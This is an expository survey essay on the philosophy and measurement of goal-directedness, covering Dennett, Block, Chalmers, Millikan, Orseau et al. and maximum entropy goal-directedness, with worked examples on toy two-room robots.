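A driver who continues with probability 0.6 falls just short of the best policy, but assuming that the driver wants to get home still helps predict the trip. Dennett judges goal attributions by whether they help someone predict behaviour. His intentional stance is therefore looser than a test of optimality, since the goal may fit the behaviour imperfectly, but also stricter, since even a perfect fit isn't enough if the goal doesn't help with prediction.

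### What the intentional stance requires

Dennett compares three ways of predicting a system. From the *physical stance*, you predict its behaviour using its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume that it works as its designer intended. You can expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, you work out which beliefs and desires a rational agent ought to have, given the system's situation and purpose, and predict that the system will act on them. If this works reliably for a wide range of behaviour, Dennett calls the system an intentional system, and he holds that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being such a system.

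Dennett tests whether this definition excludes anything by applying it to a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it stays put, and it does. Dennett still disqualifies it, because we already knew that it would stay put and made up the belief and the desire to match. The twitcher's trivial goal has the same fault, since we can't use a score sheet copied from its policy to predict anything new.

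An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, which seems to make having a goal depend on who is watching, but the observer can't choose how well the stance works. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined beings clever enough to predict people particle by particle, without needing the intentional stance. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 General Motors shares. The beings can predict every movement of the broker's fingers, but many other movements, by many other people, would have had the same effect on the market. The beings would miss what all of these have in common unless they recognised them as ways of ordering shares.

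Dennett also explains how a goal becomes specific. A simple thermostat could equally control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its goal concerns heat. If it could also recognise shivering people by sight, knew enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and could buy its own fuel, it could do few other jobs. Unlike an unread log, these additions to the thermostat's internal state affect what it does, so they limit the beliefs and goals an observer can plausibly attribute to it.

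### When is a pattern real?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes a test for whether a pattern is real. The example is a picture of 900 dots that shows five black bars, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. With enough noise, the list of exceptions is so long that describing the bars no longer saves any bits.

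Most possible behaviour fails this test, as a short count shows. Listing a thousand-step run of the toy robot takes 1,000 bits, and there are 2^1000 such runs. There are fewer than 2^981 descriptions of 980 bits or less. So fewer than one run in 500,000 has a description that saves even 20 bits. (A ten-step run is too short for the test to mean much.)

Dennett points out that naming pictures saves no bits in general. Sending the letter F takes far less than 900 bits, but a system able to name every possible 900-dot picture would need names 900 bits long. The goal "do exactly what the twitcher does" is similarly short only because "twitcher" stands for the list of its moves, and anyone who doesn't have the list can't use the goal to predict them.

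But a short description doesn't have to mention goals. "Always move" predicts the patroller's whole run, so saying that the patroller wants to change rooms adds nothing. Attributing a goal helps only if it lets us predict more than the simpler description does, or predict the same things with less work. Dennett's example of the second case is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one fixed rule. The whole grid is visible and the rule predicts every cell perfectly, but using it to predict the computer's next move would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. It is much easier to assume that the computer is trying to win and look for its best move. Some later measures of goal-directedness are modelled on this reduction in work.

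Two observers may attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person and disagree about some of what she will do next. Dennett thinks that if each is right often enough to make money by betting, both may have found real patterns, and there may be no deeper fact about which pattern describes her true beliefs. Attributing goals can still distinguish her from a lectern, even if the observers disagree about what she wants.

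### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that behaves intelligently in every possible conversation but, he says, has no intelligence. Its programmers consider every conversation that could be typed in an hour and store those in which one speaker's replies all make sense. To give that speaker a consistent character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way.

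The machine's reply therefore depends only on the whole conversation up to that point. If we treat any system's whole history as its state and write out its policy, we get the same kind of table, with a response for every possible past. Such a table could describe Aunt Bertha herself. Its responses would depend on everything she has heard and said, but it would not show how she gets from that history to her next remark.

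Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. It specifies a capacity so that people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent.

1. On this view, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

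The third premise is the controversial one. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but we can't judge Jones's ability from them. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block doesn't say what kind of processing intelligence does require, and thinks that a counterexample can work without such an account, just as we can reject a definition of life that makes paper clips alive without having a better definition.

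The argument can be adapted to goals, although Block doesn't do this. Suppose Aunt Bertha wants to end the conversation and go home, and the programmers write her replies accordingly. Whatever the judge types, the machine's reply tends to bring the conversation to a close. We could predict its replies well by assuming that it wants to go home. Yet it never compares two replies to see which would end the conversation sooner. The programmers did that when they wrote the table. If having a goal requires making such comparisons, the machine doesn't have one, and we couldn't learn this from a complete list of what it would do after every possible history.

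### Is the table too big to matter?

Block estimates that an hour's conversation would require about 10^1500 stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. But the view Block is criticizing is about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible for the argument to work.

Dennett raised the problem of size in 1978, when he responded to an early version of Block's paper. According to Block, Dennett accepts a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the search for an answer. Block replies that this gives up the original view, because it puts a condition on the inner process. The condition may also fail to separate people from the machine. People may not meet it if it requires avoiding the explosion altogether, since our brains may only postpone the explosion. If postponing is enough, some version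 of the machine may pass. Block also imagines a computer that imitates you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. This computer needn't involve any explosion, but Block doubts that it would be thinking.

Block and Dennett can both be right because they defend different claims. Block's machine shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee a particular kind of process. But its table would have to be so large that, in practice, a system that copes with long and varied histories almost certainly isn't using one. *True Believers* relies on that practical point when it says that success with the intentional stance severely limits how a believer can work inside.

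The table's size doesn't rule it out in the toy building. A table with an entry for every sequence of rooms needs only 1,023 entries for ten steps, which would fit into 128 bytes of memory. (It would need about 10^30 entries for a hundred steps and 10^90 for three hundred.) Someone could therefore build a settler that looks up each move in such a table. If you carried it to L, it would go back to R, just like a settler that follows two rules. For ten steps, no test of their behaviour could tell the two apart. Changing their internals could, because changing one table entry affects the response to a single sequence, while changing one of the two rules affects about half of all sequences.

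*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* also offers a reply, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner processes. It thus accepts Block's third premise but rejects the conclusion he draws from it. This reply is harder to apply to the two settlers. They do the same things in every case during the ten steps, so if one has a goal and the other doesn't, the difference can't lie in what they do during those steps.

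### Can a rock be a patroller?

If behaviour doesn't settle whether a system has goals, an observer might look for the right process inside it. But if an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam is right, inner processes would be as easy to attribute as trivial goals. Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical system open to outside influences implements every *finite automaton*, a device with finitely many states and a rule for which state comes next. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof and replies to it.

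Putnam assumes that signals from a rock's surroundings keep changing it, so that between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If "R" stands for all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "L" for those in the other three, the rock goes through R L R L R L R, like the patroller. If "R" instead stands for the states in the first, second and fourth minutes, and "L" for the rest, the rock goes through R R L R L L L, like the twitcher.

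This works only because the rock's states never repeat. If the rock were in the same state in both the first and second minutes, we couldn't call that state "R" in the first and "L" in the second. States that include the whole history never repeat either, so a reward on histories can favour any run.

Chalmers objects that Putnam has reproduced only one run of the automaton. An automaton's rule also covers transitions that don't happen in that run. A system implements the automaton only if it would go from any given state to the right next state, however it got there. Nothing guarantees that the rock would do this. If its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have entered a state that is neither "R" nor "L".

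But Chalmers finds that adding a clock and a dial to the rock meets this objection. The clock runs through a fixed sequence whatever happens, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. With these, the rock implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. The clock and dial aren't enough for an automaton with inputs, because the rock would go through the same states whatever the inputs were.

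Adding the history brings the problem back. An input memory is a part of a system that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Chalmers proves that a system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that would produce the same outputs from the same inputs. For example, a device that always outputs 0 would, with these additions, also implement an automaton that tests whether each input number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. By the same reasoning, a settler with an unread log and a dial implements an automaton that weighs up both rooms before every move and always chooses R.

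To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires the automaton's state to have several parts, each located in a different region of the physical system. Each part's next state may depend on the others, and the transitions must be right for every combination of the parts' states. To meet this requirement with a log, each part would have to record the contents of all the others. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. No realistic system could pass in this way, but Chalmers admits that impossibly large ones still could, and he leaves open what further condition would exclude them.

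### What Chalmers's reply does for goals

Chalmers's requirement about unrealised transitions excludes goals that depend on relabelling a single run. Labels that make the rock count as patrolling don't specify what it would have done if we had interfered. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. An observer who has only the ten letters of a robot's run has only a trace, and would need further experiments to apply Chalmers's requirement.

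Doing those experiments would not rule out trivial goals, because such goals already cover histories that never occur. Block's machine likewise has correct responses to remarks that nobody makes. Responding correctly in such cases therefore shows that a system has a certain policy, but not that the policy serves a nontrivial goal.

The requirement of separate parts is more useful. It could distinguish a robot that compares two rooms from one that looks up the answer, because the first has parts that represent the options and affect one another. But we still have to specify which arrangements of parts amount to pursuing a goal. We can then use Chalmers's account of implementation to check whether a robot has such an arrangement.

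### Goals that come from a system's origin

The accounts so far are based on what a system does or how it works now, but another tradition is based on where it came from. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues for defining a thing's *proper function* by its history. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because pumping by earlier hearts helps to explain why there are hearts today. A malformed heart that has never pumped still has that function. Millikan argues that definitions that ignore history can't properly account for things that are unable to perform their function.

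Later versions of the theory count more kinds of history. *Functions and Populations* (2024) defends a version in which a trait's function is whatever activity caused it to persist or reproduce more than others in a population. The members of the population must affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing, which excludes much of the physical world. For example, a hard pebble that outlasts the soft pebbles around it gains no function from this unless the pebbles affect one another's survival.

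Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment shows how strict a theory that ties goals to origin can be. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson thought the copy would have no thoughts, because it has never had the contact with the world that would give its words meaning. If goals depend on origin, it also has no goals at first, though we could predict it as well as we could have predicted Davidson. Dennett's standard would count it as a believer from the start.

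Redefining Swampman's present state couldn't settle this disagreement, because Swampman and Davidson have the same present state. Adding a memory of the past doesn't help, since Swampman already seems to remember Davidson's childhood. A log is a physical record in the present, and the events it describes may never have happened. Even an accurate list of everything a system has observed and done would usually leave out what matters to Millikan, such as the selection of its ancestors or its designer's reasons. Learning is a partial exception. If a robot has learned to go to R because going there brought it rewards, its goal comes at least partly from its own history.

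On this view, Block's machine has the function of imitating Aunt Bertha if programmers wrote its table for that purpose, but it has no function if the same table arose by cosmic accident. Block thinks the accidental machine would be exactly as unintelligent as the original, because both merely look up replies.

Origin also gives functions to many things that don't seem to have goals, such as kidneys. So someone who explains goals by origin has to add a condition that separates agents from organs, and the intentional stance or an account of inner processes might supply it. Combining accounts in this way would suit Millikan, who elsewhere calls it pointless to argue over the one correct analysis of function and prefers to ask what each notion is useful for.

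### Verdicts on the settler, the patroller and the twitcher

Under each of these positions, the ten-step runs alone aren't enough to decide whether the robots have goals, so the table lists the other facts needed. Block's column extends an argument about intelligence to goals. The last column assumes that design and learning can give a robot goals in the way that selection gives organs functions.

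| Robot | Dennett | Block | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler | Wants to be in R if this predicts more than "leave L and stay in R", such as how it gets round obstacles | May have a goal if it compares the rooms, but not if it looks up each move | Has the goal of being in R if someone built or trained it for that |
| Patroller | Has no goal if "always move" predicts just as well; may have one if it makes up for missed visits | One fixed rule is probably too simple a process | Has the goal of checking rooms if someone built it as a watchman, but not if a short circuit makes it move |
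| Twitcher | Has no goal unless something besides its list, such as where parcels arrive, predicts its moves | Has no goal if it only reads out ten instructions | Has the goal of delivering parcels if someone wrote its list for that, but not if the list came from coin tosses |

The positions differ most clearly when the agent breaks down. Suppose a designer built the settler to be in R, and its wheels jam after the first step. On Dennett's account, it becomes like the lectern. On an account based on origin, it still has the goal of being in R but can no longer act on it.

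The twitcher can go wrong without breaking down. Suppose someone wrote its list to match the parcel deliveries, and the parcels then start to arrive at other times. A rational agent that wanted the parcels and knew about the change would adjust its route, but the twitcher keeps to its list. Dennett would stop attributing the goal to the twitcher, because doing so now gives the wrong predictions. If the goal comes from the twitcher's origin, it is still trying to deliver parcels and failing.

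## Can a measure of goal-directedness avoid the trivial answer?

On Dennett's account, attributing a goal to a system has to help us predict what it does, but he gives no number for how much it must help. Several researchers have tried to quantify this. Any such measure must avoid giving the top score to a goal copied from the behaviour. The observer can prevent this by penalising complicated goals or by limiting what a goal may refer to.

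### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. An observer can explain it as a *device*, by giving a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, by naming a goal and working out which outputs would serve it. A falling stone is better explained as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The go program AlphaGo contains a network that can pick strong moves just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Even so, "it wants to win at go" is a far shorter explanation of those moves than a list of the network's weights.

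The comparison uses Bayes' theorem. Every device and every goal starts with some weight and gives the observed outputs some probability. If M_d and M_g are the weighted averages of these probabilities for devices and for agents, and the observer starts out undecided between the two, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{run}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to its own last move and to the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10^14 deterministic rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a higher probability.

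| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

Each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the odds on the straight run favour the agent by more than 900 to 1. On another run, the triangle moved towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent with a single fixed goal explained this run worse than a device did, scoring 92.1 against 64.5. Allowing the agent to switch goals occasionally lowered its score to 30.3. Switches have a low probability because an agent that could change its goal at every step would fit any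 run.

In these experiments, a device can react to the last move, but a goal can depend only on the triangle's position. A small version of the test for the two-room robot (not from the paper) shows how much such choices matter. Suppose a device moves with a fixed but unknown probability in each room. An agent wants either R or L, with equal weight, and takes the better action with a fixed but unknown probability. If k of n actions are of one kind, averaging over all values of the unknown probability gives

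$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

The settler moves once in L and stays nine times in R, so the device explanation gives its run a probability of 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20. The agent explanation gives it 1/11. The probability that the settler is an agent is therefore 20/31, or about 0.65. The last column of the next table adds two more goals, changing rooms and not changing rooms, and weights all four equally.

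| Robot | Probability of being an agent, goals about the room only | With goals about changing rooms added |
|---|---|---|
| Settler | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Patroller | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Twitcher | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Once goals may refer to the previous room, the patroller's classification changes from almost certainly a device to probably an agent, although its run is the same. The twitcher's 0.56 means very little, because both explanations predict its run worse than a fair coin does. They give the run probabilities of 1/2,772 and 1/3,600, while a fair coin would produce it with probability 1/1,024.

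### What a trivial goal costs

With so few possible goals, no trivial goal gets into the competition. To cover every computable device, Orseau and his co-authors propose a weight of 2^−ℓ for a device whose shortest description takes ℓ bits, and they apply the same idea to goals. A trivial goal can then be very expensive. Suppose the robot sees whether a lamp is on or off before each of its ten actions. It could have seen 2 different things before the first action, 4 different sequences before the second, and 1,024 before the tenth. A goal of doing exactly what the robot does has to specify the right action in each case, so its table has

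$$2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1{,}024 = 2{,}046$$

entries. Each entry chooses between two actions, so if the table has no pattern, it costs 2,046 bits. One run contains only ten actions, so the perfect fit of a trivial goal saves ten bits compared with a coin. The goal would need 205 runs to overtake the coin.

By then, a device that uses the same table fits equally well. Whether the observer calls the system an agent depends on which description is shorter, "follow this table" or "want to follow this table". The device description should be shorter, but only slightly.

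The same closeness causes trouble for real goals. Any agent can be redescribed as a device that contains a planning program and a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that, under the most general simplicity weighting, this adds at most a fixed number of bits to the description, however long the run. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed that limit. They suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, but not penalizing agents for planning. Everything might then look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. The penalty for the patternless trivial goal would then be 4,092 bits. They offer the doubling only as an example, and a different factor would move the line between agents and devices.

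### Why simplicity doesn't settle what a system wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more basic limit. They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the full policy π still has to find the pair (p, R), constrained only by p(R) = π. Any reward function can satisfy this constraint, because some planner always produces π from it.

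The natural remedy is to prefer simple pairs. But three absurd pairs are always among the simplest:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does
- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does.

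The second pair is Shah's score sheet. To see why these pairs are simple, start from any pair that produces π, including the one we would consider correct. A short program can run that pair to obtain π and then build an absurd pair around it. If K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, and p_π is the planner that ignores rewards, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. Similar inequalities hold for the other two pairs.

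Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct pair for a human is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They state this part as a conjecture because no one has a formal definition of the correct pair.

Given this result, the table takes 2,046 bits only if it has no pattern. A chess program's policy follows from a short instruction to search for the move most likely to win. "Make the move that such a search would choose" is therefore a trivial goal for the program, and it is barely longer than the goal of winning. So a penalty for complexity can rule out trivial goals for patternless behaviour, to which we had little inclination to attribute a goal anyway, but not for systematic behaviour.

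Armstrong and Mindermann consider several other penalties. Including running time doesn't help, because a planner that ignores rewards can run as fast as the policy. Penalizing only the reward's complexity gives the zero reward no penalty, and penalizing only the planner's complexity gives Shah's score sheet a small one. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but someone could build other absurd pairs by splitting the complexity between planner and reward.

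A pair is also about as simple as its reverse, which negates the reward and uses a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She might want money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. The small test of the settler has the same flaw. It gives the run a probability of 1/11 whether the settler wants R and always acts well or wants L and always acts badly. The observer concludes that the settler is probably an agent without learning which room it wants.

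People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn those assumptions from observation alone. One such assumption is that an agent does better than chance by its own standards. This assumption would rule out the settler that wants L, but we can't justify it by observing the settler.

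### How the choice of state changes what is simple

The length of a description depends on its language, which includes the choice of state variables. If the state is the room, "be in R" is about as short as a goal can be. If the only variable is whether the robot has just changed rooms, the shortest goal is the patroller's, and "be in R" becomes "have changed rooms an odd number of times", which requires counting.

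The twitcher can have a short goal too, if its list matches the parcel deliveries and the state includes the location of the latest parcel. "Be in the room with the parcel" is then as short as the settler's goal. If the parcels are real, an observer can check where they are without watching the robot. If the observer made them up to match the run, their timetable takes ten bits to describe, and a fair comparison has to add those bits to the length of the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann note that switching languages changes every description length by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as you like. An observer could therefore choose a language in which whichever goal they favour takes one symbol.

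Redefining the state as the whole history is less harmful than this. The settler's goal still depends only on the last room, and specifying where in the history to look takes only a few extra bits. The redefinition makes a trivial goal expressible but no shorter. Under a complexity penalty, the settler therefore keeps its goal, and a patternless table's goal still takes 2,046 bits to describe. The remaining difficulties existed before the redefinition, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers both cases because it allows the state to contain the whole history.

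### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) limits what goals may refer to instead of penalizing their length. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices from a goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time.

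1. Choose the *target*, the variables a goal may depend on. Here the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, with a utility of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. These policies have the form

$$P(\text{towards the cheese}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

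where β measures how strongly the goal controls the choice. At β = 0 the mouse tosses a coin, and as β grows it almost always goes to the cheese.

3. Choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. This is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does, and subtract the same average for a random guess:

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

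A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, because the best prediction is then certain and its logarithm is zero. For a system with several decisions D, each made after seeing some information I_D, the score for a utility function U is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \ln \pi'(D \mid I_D) - \ln \frac{1}{n_D} \right) \right]$$

Here π′ ranges over the policies from step 2, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. If the observer has a target but no particular utility function, the score is the highest that any utility function on the target achieves.

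The score ranges from zero to the sum of ln n_D over all decisions, where n_D is the number of options at decision D. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores zero, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one for the goal. For ten choices between two options, the maximum is 10 ln 2, or 6.93. The maximum grows with the number of decisions because a longer task can provide more evidence. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score. A system also scores zero for any goal whose outcome it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes to it. MacDermott and his co-authors point out that a minus sign could distinguish the two, but they leave it out for simplicity.

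One experiment used a grid where the wind sometimes pushes an agent towards a cliff. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time, some utility function on positions gave it a score of 26.1. When it acted at random 90% of the time, the best score was 0.09. Another experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier by enlarging it. As the goal grew from one square to three, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies did well by luck, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four squares. The best score over all utility functions stayed above 32, because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal of reaching only those. A high score is evidence that the system pursues something close to the attributed goal, but the best-fitting goal may not be the one that produced the policy.

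MacDermott and colleagues recognise that every measure of this kind needs a way to avoid trivial goals. They let the observer leave the system's own actions out of the target. For example, a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, finds it half the time, so it scores zero when the target is getting the cheese. If the target is the direction it moves, the goal of going left predicts every choice and the mouse scores 0.69. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions and the utility function can be complicated enough. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

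### Scores for the settler, the patroller and the twitcher

To score the toy robot with the room as the target, give each room a fixed value and add up the values over the ten steps. Either room is one step away from either room, so a choice never affects what later steps can earn. The policies from step 2 therefore choose R with the same probability at every step. The best prediction uses the robot's actual share of steps that end in R. If that share is f, the score in natural-log units, or *nats*, is

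$$10\,\bigl[\ln 2 + f \ln f + (1-f)\ln(1-f)\bigr]$$

with 0 ln 0 counted as zero. The settler has f = 1 and scores 10 ln 2 = 6.93. The patroller and the twitcher each spend five steps in R, so f = 1/2 and they score 0.

The same formula applies if the target is whether the room changed, with f as the share of steps that change it. The patroller changes room every time and scores 6.93. The settler changes once, and the twitcher six times:

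$$6.93 + \ln 0.1 + 9 \ln 0.9 = 3.68 \qquad 6.93 + 6\ln 0.6 + 4 \ln 0.4 = 0.20$$

The settler's 3.68 comes from a goal of *not* changing rooms, which predicts nine of its ten steps.

| Target | Settler | Patroller | Twitcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupied | 6.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the room changed | 3.68 | 6.93 | 0.20 |
| Whole history | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |

If the target is the whole history, Shah's utility function makes each robot's policy the only optimal one. Raising β then brings the prediction as close to certainty as we like, so all three robots get the maximum score. Limiting the target to states no longer prevents this, because in Van Roy's formula for updating the history, each new state includes the latest action. A goal about states is therefore also a goal about actions, which an observer may miss because the target has no separate entry for actions.

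Deleting the actions from the history wouldn't help here, because the sequence of rooms shows whether the robot moved. All three robots still get 6.93 when the target is only the room and the time, or only the last four rooms, because a reward on either can make the twitcher's run the single best. The result also depends on how the utility function combines the steps. If it can be any function of all ten rooms together, instead of a sum of fixed values, the first row of the table becomes the same as the third.

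Adding variables to a target removes no goals, so it can never lower a score. The settler keeps its 6.93, but discrimination is almost entirely lost. With the whole history as the target, a utility of ln π(a | h) for taking action a after history h makes any policy π its own best prediction, and the robot's score becomes

$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi) = 10 \ln 2 - H(\pi)$$

where H is the *entropy*, or total randomness, of its choices. The score now tells us only how predictable the robot is. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step still scores zero, provided the observer knows its policy. If the observer has seen only one of its runs and scores that run alone, it gets 6.93 like the others.

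MacDermott and his co-authors give a reason not to ban the past from targets altogether, convenient as that would be. Some systems pursue whatever goal an instruction names. An observer who leaves the instruction out of the target sees a robot that fetches coffee on some days and tea on others, and gives it too low a score. If the instruction came an hour ago, the target has to include variables from an hour ago. They therefore treat a score as the evidence that one set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score may mean only that the observer chose the wrong variables.

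### Can a measure be objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that no measure of goal-directedness reveals a property of the system itself, because a score only describes how well a formal model fits the system. They begin with variations on the example of the mouse looking for cheese in a grid. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering at random gets the mouse as much cheese as any other behaviour. If a stone replaces the mouse, it can't move, so its random behaviour and its best behaviour are the same. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

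These cases are only a minor problem for MEG. Each scores zero because the system's choices don't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. But a mouse's behaviour in a grid without cheese gives us no evidence about whether it likes cheese, so zero is the correct score.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, some protein, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. The observer has to choose among these descriptions before calculating anything, and can always add another condition to a goal. The robot's scores support this, since each target gives a different ranking.

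Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that looking inside a system won't settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. Many different sets of weights can do the same job, and a goal may partly lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese although all it recognises is something yellow. Adding a second mouse makes the calculations much harder, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

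The best reply is that scores are relative to a target but not subjective. A car's speed is relative to a frame of reference, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Similarly, once two observers agree on the target, the kinds of utility function and the environment, the settler's behaviour determines its score. We can also test many questions about detail by experiment. For example, we can swap the cheese to find out whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece.

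The comparison with speed is limited, though, because a simple formula converts a speed from one frame to another, while no formula converts a score for one target into a score for another. The patroller and the twitcher both score 0 on the room, but they score 6.93 and 0.20 on changes of room. The reply therefore works only if the observer can defend the choice of target. There is less disagreement here than Rajcic and Søgaard's title suggests, because they say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as users make the assumptions clear and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

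Their experiment with the networks also proves less than they claim, because failing to read a task from raw weights doesn't show that nothing inside a working system relates to its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a rough map from the internal activity of a language model that was navigating a grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often failed because its map was poor. But the prompt had told the model where to go, so the experiment tests how it pursued a goal, not whether it had one.

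### Newer measures

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) separates two reasons why behaviour can leave a goal uncertain. Several goals may produce the same policy in every situation that can arise, so watching for longer never separates them. Or the goals may produce different policies that happen to have given the same run so far. If G is the goal, Z the group of goals that share a policy, and ξ the observed run, then

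$$H(G \mid \xi) = H(G \mid Z) + H(Z \mid \xi)$$

Suppose the toy robot is equally likely to want to be in R, to avoid L, to change rooms or to be in L. The observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about its goal. If the robot pursues its goal perfectly, two steps are enough to identify its policy, which removes 1.5 bits on average. The other half bit remains because wanting to be in R and wanting to avoid L produce the same behaviour. Letting goals refer to the whole history adds any number of new goals, but the robot still has only a limited number of policies. Watching the robot can identify at most its policy, so the extra goals can add uncertainty that observation can't remove.

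Changing a system's environment can sometimes help identify its goal when watching it doesn't. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then makes a cold room colder, so the goal of keeping the room warm no longer predicts its behaviour. Levine also describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that choose well under many such changes when told what has changed. An observer who knows what such an agent wants can infer from its choices an approximate model of how the relevant part of the world works. Without that knowledge, many combinations of goal and world model fit the same behaviour. Rewiring is a useful test only if the goal is about something other than the system's actions. The thermostat's trivial goal, to switch on whenever the room is cold, still fits its behaviour after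 it is connected to the air conditioner.

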